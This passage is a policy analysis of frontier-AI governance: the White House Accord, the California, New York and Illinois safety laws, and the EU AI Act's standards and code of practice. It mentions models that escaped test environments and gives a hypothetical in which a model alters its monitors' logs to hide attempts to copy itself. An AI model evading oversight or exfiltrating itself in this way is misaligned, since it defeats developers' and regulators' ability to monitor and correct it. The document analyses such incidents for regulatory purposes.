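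The president's signature gives the companies little protection, because only Congress can exempt them from the antitrust laws. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 can limit the damages that standards bodies face, but it covers only organisations with open and balanced procedures, and it does not extend to the companies that take part in them. Six competitors meeting in private would have trouble qualifying. They could ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a proposed standard, though a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

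These limits push the companies toward separate internal standards, which are legally safer but make a common baseline less likely. The companies could reduce the legal risk by letting an open standards body write the tests while each company decides alone when to release its models. That would give up some of the speed that makes the Accord attractive.

### The value of a quick agreement

Supporters can point out that the companies agreed to the Accord within weeks of the incidents that prompted it, while a regulation could have taken years. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step". The companies can also revise their controls whenever models change, without waiting for an agency to amend a rule.

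The Accord also covers a danger that government testing before release can miss. Mascellino reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Such incidents can happen before a model is released. An official who receives a model 30 days before release cannot prevent something that happened during training, so the developer needs its own controls in place during training.

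The same incidents are also the best evidence against relying on the companies. The companies often disclosed the breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's November report. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, for which government researchers run crash tests, publish the data and set national safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

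Trump and the companies left open the possibility of a law, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, contains many of the same principles. The companies' standards could help legislators, just as agencies turn private engineering standards into regulations by referring to them. But the companies would first have to publish their standards, which they have not promised to do.

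## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law carries penalties, unlike the White House Accord. The state's Attorney General can already sue a large developer for breaking its own published safety rules, for up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In all three states, the developer still writes the rules, and the state requires it to publish and follow them.

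### One template, three states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to change it because she thought it lacked "adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, which bring the act into line with California's law, on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

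Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July, but JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that he signed on a Monday, and 6 July was a Monday.

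The three enacted texts share most of their wording: the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Each covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

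A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from using its models inside the company. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

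| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
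| Who may write further rules | Office of Emergency Services, to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports | The new office, including extra reporting duties | No general rulemaking clause; the emergency agency designates equivalent federal rules |
| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

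Smaller frontier developers have to publish a shorter report on each model, report incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but owe no penalty under those clauses.

The penalties are low for large developers, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to that penalty. New York's original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. None of the three laws specifies how to count violations, so an Attorney General might argue that each day without a required document counts as a separate violation.

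New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A developer that doesn't file can owe a penalty of $1,000 a day. The agencies can impose this penalty themselves after a hearing, but the laws' larger penalties require a lawsuit.

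New York's office has the widest power to write rules. It can consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks directly or to provide more information after an incident. The clause granting this power is about reporting and publication, but does not mention setting a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back.

### What a self-written framework can catch

A framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that completes a simulated attack on a water utility more than once in 100 attempts. In testing, the model succeeds six times in 100 attempts, and the developer releases it anyway. An Attorney General doesn't need to prove that six successes are dangerous, because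 the developer broke its own limit.

A second developer writes only that it "considers the results of cyber tests". It also counts six successes, discusses them for an afternoon and releases its model. Because it has kept its promise, it faces no penalty, while the first developer faces one for the same conduct. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise both to promise less. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, since customers and journalists can compare the two frameworks and ask why one has no limit. New York also requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California and Illinois leave out those words. That might help New York's Attorney General challenge the second framework as not detailed enough.

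All three laws also allow a developer to change its limit by modifying its framework, and give it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. After a bad test on Thursday, the first developer could raise its limit to ten on Friday, release the model on Saturday and explain the change almost a month later. This would carry some risk, because the report it publishes with the model must summarise the test results and the steps it took to follow the framework, and an Attorney General could argue that leaving the old limit on the website was misleading.

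The laws improve on the Federal Trade Commission's power to punish deception, because a company cannot avoid them by making no promises. It must also explain its approach to incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a standards body published a good test for attacks on utilities, each large developer would have to explain its approach to standards of that kind, but none would have to adopt the test.

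The water-utility model shows another gap. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
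- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

When a model guides an amateur through a cyberattack, a human still directs the attack, so it probably falls outside the definition unless it also releases something that counts as a chemical weapon. A developer could therefore leave this kind of help out of its framework. An attack that an AI agent planned and carried out entirely after a single instruction would be more likely to meet the definition.

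Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has kept its promises. Attorneys general can use their general powers to demand documents in an investigation, but none of these laws gives state officials a right to test a model. California and Illinois rely partly on employees. Both states prohibit retaliation against staff who work on the risk of serious incidents and report a violation or a serious danger, and both require large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. In California, an employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

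### One incident, three reports

Suppose a large developer is using a new model internally to write software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, an engineer finds that the model has been altering the logs its human monitors read, apparently to hide attempts to copy itself elsewhere. This did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The evidence already supports a reasonable belief that the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception is a "critical safety incident" under all three laws. Investigators confirm the incident at noon on Wednesday.

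| | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 21 March, or 23 March if discovery means Wednesday's confirmation |
| New York | The office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March; arguably noon on Saturday 11 March |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March |

New York's later time is possible because its 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from the facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours under each law to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

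The agencies must review the reports and may pass them to other officials, including federal ones, but they cannot order the developer to shut the model down. If the developer reported on time and followed its framework, it has not broken these reporting or framework duties, however alarming the incident. But if the developer promised in its framework to suspend any model that tampers with monitoring, and kept this one running, all three Attorneys General could sue. Penalties for a first violation in each state could total up to $3 million.

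Many worrying incidents would not count as reportable. The other three categories require a death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. For example, a model might break out of a test environment and into another company's computers, as models did in incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. If nobody is hurt, the damage is limited and the model did not deceive its developer, none of the three laws clearly requires a report.

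Only California's law was in force during 2026, so New York and Illinois could not have penalised a developer under theirs. A penalty in California requires a civil suit, which would normally leave a public record, but an investigation might not leave one. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries from 1 January 2027, but these need not mention investigations or penalties. A year with no reported incidents would be hard to interpret because the law defines incidents narrowly.

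### Auditors that a developer must hire, and auditors that a state approves

According to CSIS, California legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York legislators dropped it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept a related requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

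In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor and does not need the state's approval for its choice. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no notes.

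The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency duties, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. One of those duties is to follow the framework, so the auditor could catch the developer that set a limit of one success and released a model with six. If the auditor finds that the second developer considered its cyber tests, however, the auditor must report that it complied. The Accord's audits have the same weakness, but an Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get a redacted copy, so they may know less than the auditor unless they obtain more through an investigation.

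A developer that skips the audit can be penalised up to $1 million for a first violation. There is no separate penalty for an audit that finds violations, but the Attorney General can use the findings to pursue them. Passing the audit does not protect a developer from enforcement, because the law contains no safe harbour.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state agency responsible estimated costs of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of AB 1405.

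Under SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organisation is an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has recognised for its expertise in assessing risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, called these organisations "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and its procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

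California's law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". If someone later sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an earlier version, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators had a good reason to drop this presumption, since a lenient certifier could have sold protection from lawsuits, but dropping it also removed the main financial reason to seek certification.

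Illinois therefore requires audits but does not approve auditors. For its Illinois audit, a developer could hire an organisation recognised by California, which approves auditors but does not itself require audits. This would help to show that the auditor was competent. However, California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so some developers may need an auditor before California has recognised any.

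### The federal challenge

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to limit state regulation of AI. It creates an AI litigation task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws and outlines restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, CSIS reports. The funding at risk includes money for broadband, according to IAPP.

The order does not by itself repeal any state law. A valid federal statute or regulation could override one, but Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws earlier in 2025. Developers have to obey a state law until Congress acts or a court blocks it. The task force must therefore persuade judges, and each of its likely arguments has problems.

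A challenger could argue that a state is regulating interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress. A frontier developer can't easily make a separate model for Illinois, so one state's rule may affect people in every state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the affected pigs came from other states. The three AI laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, which should help the states defend them. A challenger would also have difficulty arguing that existing federal rules displace these laws, because no federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier models.

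Developers may have a better argument based on free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could object that requiring a framework likewise makes it publish opinions on a controversial subject. The states would reply that they are asking for facts about a product and its risks, which governments often require companies to disclose.

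The threat to withhold broadband money could lead a state that needs it to weaken its law, even without a federal court victory. But federal officials generally need authority from Congress to attach new conditions to grants, so a state that lost money could sue. The threat did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act after Trump issued the order, or Pritzker and Newsom from signing their bills in 2026.

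The California Legislature acknowledged that federal law can preempt SB 53. It also included an unusual exception for cases where the law "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Pentagon's contract for a model forbade the developer to disclose an incident, the developer could have a defence for not reporting it to California. The exception covers only the conflict, so it would not excuse the developer from publishing a framework for its other models.

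### A useful minimum or a costly patchwork

The administration objects mainly that developers will have to follow different rules in each state. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, describe Illinois's law as part of an "emerging patchwork". The differences are fairly small so far. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois uses the same core template. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from adding their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

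A large developer could write one framework for all three states and send every incident report within 72 hours. It would still have to register twice, pay two sets of fees and commission an annual audit. These costs are probably modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Separate offices can also interpret the same wording differently, and New York's office can add reporting duties that the other states do not have.

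Each law can reduce duplication if the federal government writes its own rules. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports. Illinois must designate equivalent federal rules, and following them can satisfy its whole law, but only if those rules also require independent audits. The White House Accord would probably not qualify in any of the three states because it is a set of company promises rather than a federal law, regulation or guidance document.

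The patchwork argument will grow stronger if later states abandon the common template. CSIS lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won full control of six more state governments. A national law could settle the differences between states, but one reworked federal bill they describe would override only less strict state laws.

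CSIS sees the states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. They already serve that purpose to some extent on auditing, where Illinois and California are trying different approaches that Congress could compare. They serve it less well on frameworks, because all three states have nearly identical rules and will learn much the same thing.

Having several enforcers also means that one can act when another can't. If California's Attorney General lacks the staff for a complicated case against a local company, New York's can sue over the same broken promise. But none of the three laws gives its enforcer a laboratory like CAISI's, so they may all depend on the same auditors, employees and published reports. And because each state enforces whatever the developer wrote, adding more states would do little about a framework that promises only to consider the results.

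## The EU AI Act's technical standards and code of practice

Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, the European Commission can order a developer to fix a dangerous frontier model even if the developer has kept every promise in its own safety framework. The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. State officials have no such power under the new laws in California, New York and Illinois.

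The Act turns its broad duties into detailed ones in two ways. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, private standards bodies write technical standards and national authorities do most of the enforcement. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, independent experts wrote a code of practice and the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules. The experts finished the code in about ten months, while the first technical standard took more than three years.

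### How a European standard gets its legal force

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company will have to manage the software's risks, train it on suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act does not define that level or specify how to measure it. EU product law has left such details to European standards since 1985, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

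The Commission first sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts from industry, civil society and universities apply to join through their national bodies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Seven Commission officials were following the committee's work in early 2026, but they have no vote and do not draft. Each draft goes out for public comment, called the enquiry, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if it complies, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

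Once the reference appears, Article 40 of the Act gives anyone who follows the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An inspector who thinks the Lyon company's software is too inaccurate would have to show why, whereas without the presumption the company would have to show that it is accurate enough.

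The standard stays voluntary, so the company may use another method if it can persuade the authorities that the method works. For some biometric systems, however, a provider can assess its own system only if it applies a recognised standard. Otherwise, it must pay an outside assessor.

Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards are late, fall short of its request or deal poorly with fundamental rights. It can do this only if the Official Journal contains no reference to a suitable standard and none is likely within a reasonable time. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as a standard. They are harder to ignore than a standard, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

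Once the high-risk duties apply, national authorities will be able to demand documents, order corrections, take a system off the market and impose fines. They can also grant a temporary waiver for exceptional reasons such as public security. The AI Office instead handles some systems, including those built by the provider of the underlying general-purpose model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

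### One approved standard in three and a half years

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, before the Act is final |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds several problems |
| 30 April 2025 | The original deadline passes |
| 2025 | The Commission replaces its request with one that matches the final Act |
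| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Enquiry on the quality management draft |
| May 2026 | Risk management and logging drafts go to enquiry |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the quality management standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission publishes the reference to EN 18286 |

EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers the procedures a provider in any sector needs for managing quality. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates of its adoption and of the Commission's decision. If the Lyon company follows the standard, authorities must presume that it has a proper quality management system. This presumption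 does not extend to whether the software ranks applicants accurately, which is a separate requirement.

The other main drafts are further behind. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft on finding and reducing a system's risks, reached the enquiry stage only in May. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, was due to start its enquiry in February 2025 but started on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late, according to its catalogue entry. The entry lists publication for 30 May 2027, well past the target of late 2026. The Commission took three months to approve EN 18286. If it takes as long to approve the logging standard, companies will get the approved version about three months before they must comply with the Act.

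### Why the drafts were late

Some of the delay arose because the Commission requested the standards while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The committee therefore started drafting standards for requirements that could still change.

The committee also could not simply adopt an international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers management systems for AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the two have different objectives and define "risk" differently. International management standards mostly address risks to an organisation's own goals, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Ranking software that rejects good applicants because of their age might cause its owner little trouble but still be a serious risk under the Act.

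About a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. This is partly because the committee is still working on them, but the Commission's checklist for standards is also demanding. Tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is difficult when the same standard has to suit both exam-marking software and a system that controls traffic lights.

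CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. This should help the standards win acceptance, but it also gives the working groups more comments to resolve. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the quality management draft, and that 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment.

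In autumn 2025 the standards bodies tried to speed up their work. Their technical boards postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A new calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments. The boards also asked for a small group of experienced members to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed publication without a final vote if the enquiry result was positive.

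CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) acknowledges that if the members skip the vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next edition. Even if someone pointed out a real flaw in the logging standard during the enquiry, companies could still follow the flawed edition and receive the presumption of conformity, provided the Commission approved it. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

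Outside critics object to secrecy more than to delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the public cannot see its membership or minutes. The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee's working groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the membership list does not show experts' employers, an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, and headcounts do not show who has the time to write the text.

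The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that build AI and therefore much of the expertise. It also argued that drafts need not be public, since a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference. In November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

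The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was "aware and concerned" about the delay. Missed deadlines are one of the grounds that allow it to write common specifications, but it said that it was not planning to write any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

### The Omnibus moves the deadline

On 19 November 2025 the Commission asked legislators for more time by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said this was "not about backing down from the rules" but about having the standards and guidelines ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

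The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on the amendments on 7 May 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have started to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
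| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators gave their reasons in the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Both the standards and the national bodies that member states needed to set up for supervision and assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Faster drafting alone would not have solved the problem, because even if CEN and CENELEC had delivered every standard in April 2025, companies in some countries might still have had no authority to supervise them or no approved assessor to hire.

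The Commission proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, and they prevent a slow committee from postponing the law by itself. But the Lyon company will have to comply in December 2027 even if some standards are missing, unless legislators move the date again.

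The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and, from 2 December 2026, banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She mainly objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay leaves them unchanged. People who want stricter regulation can object that the delay leaves rejected applicants without the protection of those requirements until December 2027.

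### How experts wrote the code of practice

A company that develops a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when developers use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any current state law.

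The Act required the AI Office to encourage the drafting of a code of practice explaining how to carry out these duties. The Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to chair and vice-chair four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. After an opening meeting on 30 September 2024, the experts published drafts in November, December and March, revising each one in response to comments. They released the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May.

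Participants could argue with the chairs but did not vote on the text, so a minority could not formally block it. Influence could still be unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had special workshops with the chairs while other participants had less direct access.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to comply. The developers' duties began the next day, as scheduled, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply.

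The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk, and so to a small number of companies. That chapter's ten commitments include writing a safety framework, assessing each model's risks, deciding whether those risks are acceptable, and reporting incidents. Deadlines for an initial incident report range from two days, when a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. CSIS notes that the Act does not require outside evaluations. The code generally does, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

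Many commitments leave a good deal to interpretation. Commitment 8, for example, requires developers to assign responsibility for risks, provide appropriate resources and promote a healthy "risk culture". More than a year after approving the code, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this one commitment. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibilities. A technical standard might have included such details from the start, but it would probably have taken longer to write.

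### What a signature changes

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had more than two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. The list of more than 180 organisations that the Commission published a year later is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

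Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting a fine. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with an approved standard, but it should still save a company time and argument.

Companies that did not sign the code have the same legal duties as those that did. Meta must show that it meets them by other adequate means, and the Commission has warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information. Refusing the code therefore differs from declining to sign the White House Accord, because Meta is still subject to the law and has avoided only one method of complying with it.

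The American state laws may not cover the water-utility model, but the European code lists large-scale cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure, among the risks that developers must assess, even when a person directs them. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose its framework promises only to consider its test results, and it releases the model after a bad one. In California it has kept its promise, but in Europe the AI Office can argue that it failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk, whatever its framework says.

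The AI Office can then demand access to the model and evaluate it. If the office finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

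### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission made its first formal requests soon after it could enforce these rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely because it was a Monday, and 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to explain how they were complying with copyright rules and provide the summaries.

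Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Model providers can be less sure that they may decline, because Article 101 of the Act also lets the Commission fine them for failing to comply with a request.

The safety questions followed several incidents in which models got out of their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

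These are real uses of the power to check companies, and CAISI, the American testing office, cannot require such answers. But the companies are still describing their own conduct. To test their descriptions independently, the AI Office would need to evaluate the models, and in September the Commission was still building secure test environments for this. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office can draw on a lead scientific adviser, a panel of 60 independent experts and a tool for whistleblowers to report violations.

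Uuk's newsletter of 24 November describes no completed evaluation, fine or order to change a model. In an open letter summarised there, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further, using evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

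Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not use its stronger powers, since it has to gather evidence and hear the company's side before imposing a fine. It has punished large American companies under other laws, and etailment reports that in July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. AI cases are harder in one respect, because the Commission needs to show what a model can do and may not yet have the equipment to test that safely.

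### Did unified authority make the code faster?

| | High-risk standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted | JTC 21, through consensus | Experts chosen by the AI Office, after consultation |
| Who approved | The Commission | The Commission and the AI Board |
| Who enforces | Mostly national authorities | The AI Office |
| From start to approval | Almost 41 months for one standard | About 10 months for the whole code |
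| Original start of duties | August 2026 and August 2027 | August 2025 |
| Actual start of duties | December 2027 and August 2028 | August 2025 |

On its face, the table supports the view that standards stall when authority is divided. The Commission chose the code's authors, ran the process, helped approve the result and now enforces the law behind it. It has much less control over the technical standards. It can request a standard, much as the American electricity regulator can order a private body to draft a reliability standard, and it can reject the draft. But it told the Ombudsman that it could not interfere with the technical content of a draft that met the legal requirements.

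Authority over the code was also somewhat divided, because independent experts drafted it and both the AI Board and the Commission had to assess it. The Commission could have written common rules for general-purpose models if the code had been late or inadequate, just as it could have written common specifications for high-risk systems. It never had to write the common rules, and it chose not to write the specifications even after the deadline had passed. The Commission already had the authority to take over the drafting, so it probably declined because it was short of specialists and wanted to keep the industry's support.

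The safety chapter was also a smaller task. It concerns a few companies that build broadly similar products, and many of these companies already had safety frameworks when the experts started writing. The high-risk standards have to work for thousands of companies, from recruitment software firms to medical device manufacturers, and most of these companies took no part in the drafting.

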